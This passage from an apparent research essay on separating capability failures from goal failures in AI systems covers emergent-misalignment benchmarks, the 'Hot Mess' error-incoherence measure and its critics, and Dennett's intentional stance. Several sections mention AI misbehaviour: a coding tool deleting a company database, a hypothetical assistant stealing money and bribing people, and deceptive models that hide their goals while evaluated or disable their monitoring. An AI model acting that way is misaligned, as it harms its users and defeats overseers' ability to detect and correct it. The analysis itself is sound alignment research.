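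The 39% may partly reflect how the researchers measured capability. They took the GDPval and Terminal-Bench scores from a public leaderboard but ran the models in their experiment with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. If some models depend on reasoning more than others, the leaderboard scores would misstate their capability in the experiment, and that error would show up as variation "independent of capability". But models that were good at identifying the task in one setting tended to be good at it in the others, even after the researchers removed the effect of capability (agreement was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.017). Random errors in the scores would not produce such agreement, although a consistent bias against certain models could.

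An ability that varies independently of the capability score may still be a skill. In a small shopping study with detailed requests, people playing the assistant identified the product in 48% of cases, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read those people's conversations, their median success rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusion from good answers but hadn't asked the questions needed to get them.

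Some models also asked few questions. The GPT-5.4 models stopped asking after one to three turns on average, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine, and this ordering was almost the same in all three settings. Stopping early seems to be a propensity, while asking uninformative questions seems to be a lack of skill. In both cases the model does competent work on something the user didn't want, so the failure can look like a wrong goal even if the model would have been willing to do the right task.

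### Misaligned, or just worse?

Fine-tuning can create the reverse confusion, where a model seems to have acquired bad goals but has only become less capable. This problem arises in research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads a model to behave badly on unrelated questions. If the fine-tuned model gives more false answers, it may have become deceptive or may have forgotten the facts.

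In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a check for this into a benchmark, EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, hallucination and giving dangerous information. They left out questions from the subject area of the training data. To allow for different starting rates, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 20% of answers to 60% is a shift of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

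They also measured capability with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They flagged a result as possibly confounded if the model's average score on the three tests fell by more than 5 percentage points while its misalignment rose. Two of the eight models met this criterion.

| Model | Average misalignment shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
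|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The model with by far the largest shift, Ministral-3-14B, also lost the most capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But lost capability can't be the general explanation, because Gemma-3-12B shifted as much as Gemma-3-4B while doing slightly better on the capability tests. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no shift. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the shift, but training on wrong answers might still damage a model's knowledge in a way that training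 on right ones does not.

Whether lost capability could explain a shift depends on the behaviour being tested. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, a judge compares the response with a reference, so a model that has lost knowledge may fail without any change in its aims. Supplying dangerous information takes some competence, so a less capable model should be worse at it. Forgetting could partly explain Ministral-3-14B's shift of 0.73 on hallucination, but it is a weaker explanation for the model's shift of 0.64 on dangerous information.

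Flagging only average drops of at least 5 points can miss real losses. A model that dropped 12 points in arithmetic and nothing on the other two tests would lose only 4 points on average, so it wouldn't be flagged. Domingues and colleagues also score only coherent answers, much as the definition of goal misgeneralization excludes agents that have stopped functioning. But Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points (last column of the table), even though its capability score rose. Fine-tuning had made it worse at something the three tests didn't measure, and the remaining answers may not be typical. Domingues and colleagues conclude that their checks don't fully rule out lost capability as an explanation.

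### From many models to one

The 39% in Dai and colleagues' study describes differences between models. It is evidence that one number can't summarize both how well a model identifies a task and how well it carries the task out, but it doesn't show whether any single network keeps the two abilities separate. For comparison, area explains only part of the variation in perimeter across a large collection of rectangles, yet no rectangle has separate parts that hold its area and its perimeter. Likewise, two models could be equally good at shopping but differ greatly in how well they find out what a user wants because of many small differences throughout their networks.

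A strong correlation between capability and goal across models would not show that the two are inseparable within a single model. A careful developer may improve both its models' coding and the questions they ask users, using different data for each. That could produce the correlation even if changing one in a finished model would not change the other.

Evidence about a single model has to come from changing that model. EMERGE does this by comparing each model before and after fine-tuning. In the clearest case, Gemma-4-31B's deception score shifted by 0.425, while its capability score and its share of coherent answers changed by less than a point. Its behavior changed without a measurable loss of general ability, but a full separation would also require changing the model's capability without affecting its tendency to deceive. The result also doesn't show what changed inside the network,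 since fine-tuning adjusted weights in all its layers.

Prompting is a gentler way to change a model's behaviour because it leaves the weights unchanged. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to make a single model more or less cautious, but they deliberately chose easy questions, which would hardly reveal a loss of capability. Everitt and colleagues' block tasks could provide a more demanding test if someone gave the discouraging prompt in the separate ability tests as well as in the full task. If a discouraged model still estimated heights accurately when that was its only task, but built worse towers, the prompt would have reduced a single network's effort without reducing its measured ability. If its estimates also got worse, the simulated limit would fall along with the quality of the towers, and GD might barely change even though the model had stopped trying.

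## Is a failure of goal worse than a failure of capability?

A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a confused one, because many bad outcomes take skill to cause. Suppose a harmful outcome requires ten particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An agent that moves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of making all ten, while a skilled agent that aims at the outcome will nearly always reach it. But if the harm is one careless step away, as on a cliff path, the random agent will soon take that step, and a skilled agent will avoid it because falling would interfere with almost any goal.

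### Harm that takes skill

AI safety researchers have mostly worried about harm that requires skill. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent that stays competent after a shift can do more harm because it can have a larger effect on the world. They imagine a coding assistant whose misgeneralized goal is to get people to click "merge" on its proposed changes. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once the assistant is good enough at hacking, it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. They think the story is implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. An assistant with the same goal but poor hacking skills would have to keep writing useful code.

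Added competence can therefore help or harm, depending on the agent's goal. This is why moving along the capability axis alone could make things worse in Mikulik's picture, and why a better transition model can make a misdirected planner more harmful.

A competent agent with the wrong goal may also be harder to correct. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does its task as intended with one that has another goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training. A confused agent has no such reason to hide its failures, and people can usually see that something is wrong.

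In the discussion of Mikulik's two axes, one researcher suggested that capability failures might disappear as systems grow, while alignment failures get worse. That would be another reason to prioritize alignment failures, since ordinary progress would take care of capability failures. Shah and colleagues left the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization to future work. They designed many of their examples to display the failure, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

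### Following an anti-expert

The sphere-visiting agent lets us compare the two failures directly. Other researchers had trained it to learn from its companions, and Shah and colleagues tested it in 32-by-32-metre worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The agent gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting an incorrect one. In training it followed an expert that might vanish partway through an episode, so it also learned to remember the order of the spheres. It never received reward just for following the expert.

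In the tests, the partner stayed for the whole episode. One partner was an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. Over 100 random seeds, the agent paired with it scored far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or acting randomly usually earns 0 or 1, but following the anti-expert earned a substantially negative total, which kept falling as the agent visited more spheres. The agent could observe its past reward, so it had the information to notice the problem.

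The same agent got stuck when its view was flipped. A stuck agent visits no more spheres, so its score should stay close to that of an agent that does nothing. The failure of goal was clearly worse here, even by the designers' reward function.

But this result depends on the environment. Every wrong sphere carries a penalty, and the anti-expert chooses only wrong spheres, so an agent that followed it faster would lose more. In CoinRun, which has no penalties, the capability failure is worse. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in more than half of shifted levels, while one that falls into the first pit gets nothing. A single environment can show that a goal failure is sometimes worse than a capability failure, but not which is worse in general, because the damage depends on how strongly the wrong goal conflicts with the intended one.

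### When incompetence costs more

When a system is dangerous unless it is run well, a competent agent with the wrong goal can be safer than an incompetent agent with the right one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Suppose instead that a competent controller cares too much about output and too little about cost. It would waste fuel, but it would keep the reactor stable because a meltdown would end the output.

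In 2025 an AI coding tool wiped out a software company's database. Hägele and colleagues cite this as an example of a failure that seems random and serves no coherent goal. Deleting a database takes very little skill, far less than preserving one through a long series of edits.

Which danger deserves more attention therefore depends partly on how AI systems fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of misalignment assume a "supercoherent" AI that pursues a single goal, whereas people are intelligent and often a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. In a survey, five people ranked 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence. Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele and colleagues to measure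 the errors of language models.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues give a fixed model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error. A score of 0 means the model always fails the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

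Their main version of the measure uses logarithms of probabilities, but for multiple-choice answers it nearly reduces to counting. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, derive an approximation in which, apart from a constant factor,

- the error is the fraction of answers that are wrong
- the variance is the fraction that differ from the model's most common answer
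- the squared bias is the first fraction minus the second.

Suppose three models each answer a question ten times, and A is the right answer. The counts are invented.

| Model | A (right) | B | C | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| R | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

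Model P gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, so most of its error is bias. Model Q's answers are scattered. Model R is right nine times out of ten, and its single mistake counts entirely as variance because its most common answer is correct. P and R are equally consistent, but they are near opposite ends of the scale. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

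### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being shut down. For the programming problems, they recorded which unit tests the model's code passed.

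Their most robust finding is that, on every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were much more incoherent in the longer half. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short plausible argument may be able to reach only one answer to a question while a long one can reach several, in which case the answers from long arguments would vary more whichever model produced them.

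The effect of model size was mixed.

| Setting | Error-incoherence in larger or more capable systems |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Lower |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Similar or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Higher |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | No increase |
| Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, hardest GPQA questions | Tends to be higher |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimizer | Higher |

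In the last setting, Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to copy the steps of an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. They interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces inconsistent errors. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. A consistent error is worse in this respect, since every attempt repeats it. But averaging is of little use when the first attempt has already done serious damage, such as deleting a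 database.

### Is consistent error evidence of a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the counterpart of systematic misalignment. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the critic RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a propensity. The networks that imitated an optimizer, for example, all learned from demonstrations with the correct target, and the smaller ones eventually got stuck before reaching it. Those smaller networks failed consistently, but there is no reason to think they had a different target.

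A game agent that falls into the first pit of a level on every attempt has zero variance, so all of its error is bias, yet this is a capability failure. A goal failure can also count entirely as variance. Suppose an agent whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end runs into the coin in six of ten attempts at the same level. Its most common outcome is the correct one, so its four misses count as variance. By this measure, the agent is a hot mess on that level, although it pursued the same wrong goal every time.

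Language models also make consistent mistakes about facts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. They suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may cause the self-consistent errors, but they didn't test either explanation. A model that has learned a false claim will repeat it even when its goal is to answer correctly.

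These results also complicate the claim that capability failures disappear with scale. If self-consistent errors mostly reflect ignorance, some capability failures are persistent. Tan and colleagues found that the consistent share of errors grows with model size, the opposite of the trend Hägele and colleagues found on their hardest questions. Both results can be true, because Tan and colleagues used questions with short factual answers and a sampling setting that limits randomness.

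Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average deviation from the training objective and that objective's deviation from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. The first part includes both goal misgeneralization and ignorance, and their measure does not separate the two.

Most of the tasks would also have been unlikely to reveal a misgeneralized goal. As with the code-labelling system that Friedl and colleagues describe, a model that aims for the examiner's answer looks just like one that aims for the true answer unless the examiner is wrong. RobertM makes a similar point about a deceptive model, which would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. One of the paper's authors replied that such a model fits the framework because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wants. That is true once the model starts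 acting on its goal, but researchers may have finished measuring it by then.

A commenter on RobertM's post gave a better defence of the framework. If advanced systems had robust capabilities and the wrong goal, we would expect them to fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent does, because a skilled agent rarely gains by acting at random. Mostly inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence that advanced systems are not like this, though consistent errors would be poor evidence that they are. But another commenter pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to randomize, so a highly skilled player will vary its moves.

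### A large share of a small error

RobertM also asks what error-incoherence would mean for a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but that alone doesn't prevent it from pursuing a harmful goal. An author replies that this would still be a much better position, since any unintended goal would be unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

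The reply depends on the measured errors being representative. The measure weights errors by their distance from the target, which may not match the harm they cause. A model could make thousands of random errors in ordinary tasks but fail consistently in the one situation where it could disable its own monitoring. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, even though the rare consistent failure would matter most.

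The authors accepted some of the criticism. One of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. He or she proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The authors also changed their blog post to state that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors, not their number. They maintained that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

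### Larger models change their answers less

Graham and colleagues argue that the measure can produce the apparent effect of scale. Suppose a small model gets one question right seven times out of ten and always gives the same wrong answer to another. A large model gets both right nine times out of ten.

| | Total error | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0.23 |
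| Large model | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.00 |

The large model changes its answers less often overall, but its error-incoherence is over four times as high because it no longer has a question that it always gets wrong. Its remaining errors are inconsistent, which is what Hägele and colleagues set out to measure, but the increase is no reason to think that larger models behave more erratically.

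Graham and colleagues checked this on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions with Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families. They found the same on GPQA.

They also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with a different method. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each. The questions were clear and had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Another model then grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. The 16 models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to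 94% of the questions.

Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more than the original model. One described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. The two least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so Graham and colleagues could not separate these versions' inconsistency from their lost capability. Most of the other versions kept their mathematical ability but were still less consistent than the original model.

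Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long sequences of reasoning and action. The low rate of contradiction in the newer models doesn't refute that finding, because Graham and colleagues gave the models no tools or long tasks, and switched reasoning off or set it to low effort wherever a model offered it. Inconsistency in long sequences remains to be measured in these models.

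## Is the goal a property of the policy or a description chosen by the observer?

An observer chooses whether to describe an agent as having a goal, but how well that description predicts the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the observer. Daniel Dennett holds roughly this view, and his intentional stance inspired the definition of a goal that Shah and colleagues use. A realist about goals also requires a state inside the agent that represents the goal and causes the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If describing agents as having goals is only a convenience, then so is the claim that an agent kept its capability and lost its goal.

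### What the intentional stance claims

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works from what the system is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

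Dennett counts any system as a true believer if the intentional strategy, which attributes beliefs and desires to it, predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. An obvious objection, which also applies to the bottle cap's behavioural objective, is that the strategy works for everything. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing these beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. Shah and colleagues guard against such cases by requiring their examples to include a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the optimum.

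Another objection is that a cleverer observer might not need to attribute goals at all. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss the fact that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords, with the same effect on the market. Dennett writes that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but that the facts about its success are objective.

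In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact criterion. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture is regular stripes with nine dots wrong, it can be sent as a short rule for the stripes plus the positions of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each. Stripes pass the test even with a quarter of the dots wrong, since an efficient code then needs about 730 bits.

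A description of an agent's behaviour can treat the goal as a rule and the agent's mistakes as exceptions to it. The agents-and-devices test by Orseau and colleagues already works much like this, because a negative log probability is the length of a description. On the scripted misgeneralizing path in the gridworld, describing the policy by a goal took about 23 fewer bits than describing it as a device.

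### A pattern in the behaviour or a state in the network?

Dennett's example of a realist is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. The mesa-objective defined by Hubinger and colleagues is a goal in this sense, since the network has to represent it explicitly. Realism is attractive in practice because, if a goal is a state of the network, engineers might find it and change it, and could expect it to drive behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

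In reply, Dennett points out that the same pattern can arise in different ways. He made striped pictures with two programs. One printed stripes and added noise. The other scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and gave all three the majority colour. This sharpened the blurred bands into stripes, although no step specified where an edge should be. A network might similarly head for a corner through the combined effect of many weights, none of which stores "the corner". Dennett treats whether behaviour has a goal-like pattern as a separate empirical question from whether a matching pattern in the brain produces it, and doubts about the second are no reason to doubt the first.

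He also denies that a goal needs a matching inner structure to explain anything causally. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by understand it, which matters more than the sign's colour. Describing what passers-by believe identifies the difference that changes what they do. Moving the cheese in a maze tests a supposed goal in the same way, by changing what would satisfy it and seeing whether the behaviour follows.

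*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" for deciding when goal-based explanations are worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single physiological mechanism covers just those actions, but their shared goal unites them. The mouse that always goes to the upper right corner meets this condition fairly well, since each new maze requires different turns. The CoinRun agent is a weaker candidate because "run right and jump over obstacles" may cover nearly everything it does.

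Millhouse (2021) moves Dennett's account closer to realism by asking how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. If translating a network's activity into "heading for the corner" takes an enormous table, most of the pattern is in the table. The maze network only partly supports realism, because Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse but may have changed only where the network located the cheese.

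### No cheese, a black hole and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard base their objections on variations of the mouse-and-cheese example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain maximum entropy goal-directedness. In one version, the maze contains no cheese, so no route is better than any other and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

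They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues prove a mouse scores 0 when no move could bring it any cheese, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This reply is weak, because a score of 0 means that the supposed goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, which is the right result in that maze. We need another environment to learn whether the mouse wants cheese, just as we need another level to separate two goals that would produce the same moves on the current one.

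Next, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If only the mouse's final location counts as an outcome, every mouse again scores 0. If the time of arrival counts too, a mouse that hurries towards the hole can score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome. But this is a problem for one way of measuring goals, and it doesn't undermine the distinction between capability and goal.

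Replacing the mouse with a stone does affect the distinction. A stone can't move, so nothing it does could reveal whether it wants cheese. Behaviour is evidence of a goal only if the system has some capability to act on one, so we can't tell where an agent with no capability falls on the goal axis. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability-conditioned score by Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases. For a stone, the best achievable result equals the result of acting at random, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and "undefined" seems a better answer than "no goal".

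Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can both smell the cheese and observe each other's decisions. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They take this to show that a model of a single agent leaves out mutual influence, and that models which include it quickly become too large to compute. Even when the calculation is infeasible, the second mouse still faces a question of goal versus capability, and it may lose the cheese if it mistakes a bluff for a poor sense of smell.

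### "Go right" or "go to a tall, left-facing wall"?

The objection most relevant to the distinction concerns how finely to specify a goal, which Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may or may not accept cream cheese. In general, the problem is to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions plus another. Competence is relative to a goal, so the same behaviour can count as competent under one specification and incompetent under another.

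Langosco and colleagues mention that their CoinRun agent might be navigating towards "a tall, left-facing wall" instead of just moving right. On ordinary levels, the agent counts as skilled under either description. In the test where it could pass through the end wall, whether it counts as skilled depends on the description, because it ran on through the wall every time.

| Attributed goal | Verdict at a solid end wall | Verdict at a passable end wall |
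|---|---|---|
| Move right | Competent | Competent |
| Go to a tall, left-facing wall | Competent | Incompetent, because it never stops there |
| Get as far as possible from the starting point | Competent | Competent |

An observer who insisted that the wall was the goal would have to report a capability failure. "Move right" is the better description because it predicts what the agent did in both cases. But other descriptions also fit the test results, such as getting as far as possible from the start, since the agent always starts on the left. Starting it in the middle of a level might rule out one of these descriptions, but a critic could then propose another.

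A goal can be specified in endless ways, but most of the specifications are harmless. On Dennett's criterion, a condition that never changes a prediction lengthens the description for no gain. If a condition does change a prediction, we can test it. The dangerous conditions are those that change predictions only in environments nobody has tried, because goal misgeneralization goes unnoticed there.

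How precise a goal can be also depends partly on the system. Dennett points out that someone could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed equally well, so nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. If the device could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it could do far fewer other jobs without being reorganised, and there would be fewer alternatives to interpreting its goal in terms of room temperature. The CoinRun agent is closer to the simple thermostat, so there may be no fact about which of two very similar goals it has.

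The agents that preferred a yellow gem to a red line show that a more precise description of a goal can change what we expect an agent to do. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the preference to the colour channel through which an agent had learned to detect its target. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that relied on the green channel would detect a yellow gem but not a pure red line. It might also go to a green or white object, which we would not predict from the description "it wants yellow things". They also found that about 1 in 500 agents were outliers in how they learned to solve the task, so a description that fits hundreds of agents may fail for the next one trained in the same way.

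### A test that both sides could accept

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only the fit between a formal model and a system. They treat this as a consequence of Dennett's view, but Dennett explicitly resists the idea that being a believer is "in the eye of the beholder". A fit can be relative to a model and still be a matter of fact. Dennett reports a comparison by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who notes that the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't make temperature unreal. (Dennett thinks the comparison is too reassuring, because two descriptions of a person can make conflicting predictions, while the two scales never do.)

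Both sides could nevertheless accept a test of prediction:

1. Observe an agent in one set of environments, and write down a description with a goal and another without one.
2. Fix both descriptions, so that nobody can adjust them later.
3. Use each to predict what the agent will do in new environments.
4. Compare how often they are right and how much each had to specify in advance.

A realist can agree to this because an inner state that causes behaviour should make such predictions succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard could also agree, since they are open to the view that assumptions about goals are useful heuristics. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations without attributing mental states to them, and descriptions based on those observations could serve as the goal-free competitor.

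The competing explanation of the agent's behavior has to be a good one. For CoinRun, one candidate is Armstrong and colleagues' untrained policy, a random mix of rightward moves and jumps. It collects nearly as many misplaced coins as the trained agent, and it would presumably also keep going through a passable end wall. It also accounts for the trained agent's endless jumping against a solid end wall, which "move right" does not explain.

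A level where the only way forward begins with a few steps to the left would distinguish the two descriptions. An agent trying to get to the right should take those steps, while an agent with only a habit of moving and jumping right would get stuck. Getting stuck would be harder to interpret, though, because an agent might have the goal but lack the skill to find the detour.

### Predicting preferences from training

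Brown and Young made the most extensive set of such predictions, with 298 agents that had gone through well over 100 different training pipelines. Each pipeline had one or two stages, and each stage had one target object and sometimes a second object that didn't affect the reward. They tried to predict how often each agent would reach either object, or neither, in the 276 test environments. Their method, latent policy gradients, uses only the agent's training history.

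The method is the full version of the model that they used to explain retraining, so an object's value V is again the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

P(a) = e^V(a) / (e^V(a) + e^V(b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The method computes the values of the ten features (four colours and six shapes) from ten underlying variables, which all start at the same number. It then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting these variables so that the agent becomes more likely to reach its target. The simulation relies on 57 numbers shared by all agents, most of which describe how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others.

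Brown and Young measured error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed frequencies, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes are equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training matters | 0.204 |
| Both stages matter, but their order does not | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Lower bound with feature values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
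| Lower bound with object values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The method achieves 89% of the improvement over blind guessing that the best possible sum of feature values could achieve. Its error was also 0.153 on pipelines left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. When fitted to all the data, it correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference.

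Ignoring the episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this last figure to 79.0%. One likely reason is that excluding these episodes makes weak preferences look strong. For example, an agent that reached one object in three episodes out of 100 and the other in one would then have a 75% to 25% preference.

The method also failed to capture much of the effect of training order. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. For example, agents often valued the cross shape much less when it came second. Yet a version of the method that ignored order had almost the same average error.

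The gap between the two lower bounds is a numerical form of the granularity problem. An agent trained on a red cross might value red things, crosses, or red crosses in particular. Fitting a value for each object reduced the error from 0.125 to 0.092, so some agents may value a combination more or less than the sum of its parts. But this version also used 7,152 fitted numbers instead of 2,980, and the extra numbers would reduce the error in any case.

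These results count against the idea that an observer can attribute goals at will, since arbitrary feature values would not have predicted the choices of agents outside the fitting data. But they only partly satisfy the test, because the only alternative that didn't assume a goal was a guess that all outcomes are equally likely. A network trained to copy the agents' moves in some environments and predict them in others would be a much stronger baseline.

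The study also provides little evidence about whether capability is separate from goals. Brown and Young discarded mazes with unreachable squares, so a route to each object always existed. But an agent that got lost and an agent that wanted neither object both count as "neither", and the method treats this outcome as a preference. The method's closest measure of skill is a number that sets how effectively agents pursue their training targets. The fitted value implies that a fully trained agent reaches its target about 81% of the time when no other object is present. Because this number is the same for every agent and target, it can't show whether an agent's skill varies independently of its goal.

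### When would the split be more than a convenience?

The distinction between capability and goal implies that one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose an experimenter can give an agent any of ten goals and test it on ten kinds of terrain. If skill and goal are separate, the experimenter should be able to predict the agent's success in all 100 combinations from about 20 numbers, ten for how strongly it pursues each goal and ten for how well it copes with each terrain. If they are not separate, the experimenter will need closer to 100 numbers. The table gives a smaller example with invented success rates.

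| Agent and destination | Open ground | Walls | Monsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, heading for the corner | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| E, heading for the gem | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| F, heading for the corner | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| F, heading for the gem | 90% | 20% | 75% |

Separating capability from goal helps predict what agent E will do, because someone who had seen E only on its way to the corner could predict how well it would get to the gem. Agent F is good at getting round walls only when it is going to the corner, so it would be misleading to say that F "kept its capability but changed its goal" after a change of destination. F has two sets of habits, and the separation would be only a convenient way of talking about them.

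Ramanauskas and Şimşek come close to such a comparison by plotting their agents' preferences against their capabilities. Reaching an object is a poor measure of skill in their small mazes, because even an agent that acts at random usually reaches one within the 500-step limit. Speed is a better measure, since a trained agent takes 4 steps on average and a random one takes 96. But the plots compare different agents, whereas the table requires changing a single agent's destination.

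The split between capability and goal would also be only a convenience if two equally good descriptions of an agent disagreed about which of its failures were goal failures. Dennett describes two observers who predict one woman's behaviour from different accounts of what she believes and wants. Both do better than chance, and each dismisses their own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett holds that if neither can improve by learning from the other's successes, no deeper fact settles which account gives her real beliefs. A strong realist would say that facts about her brain settle it.

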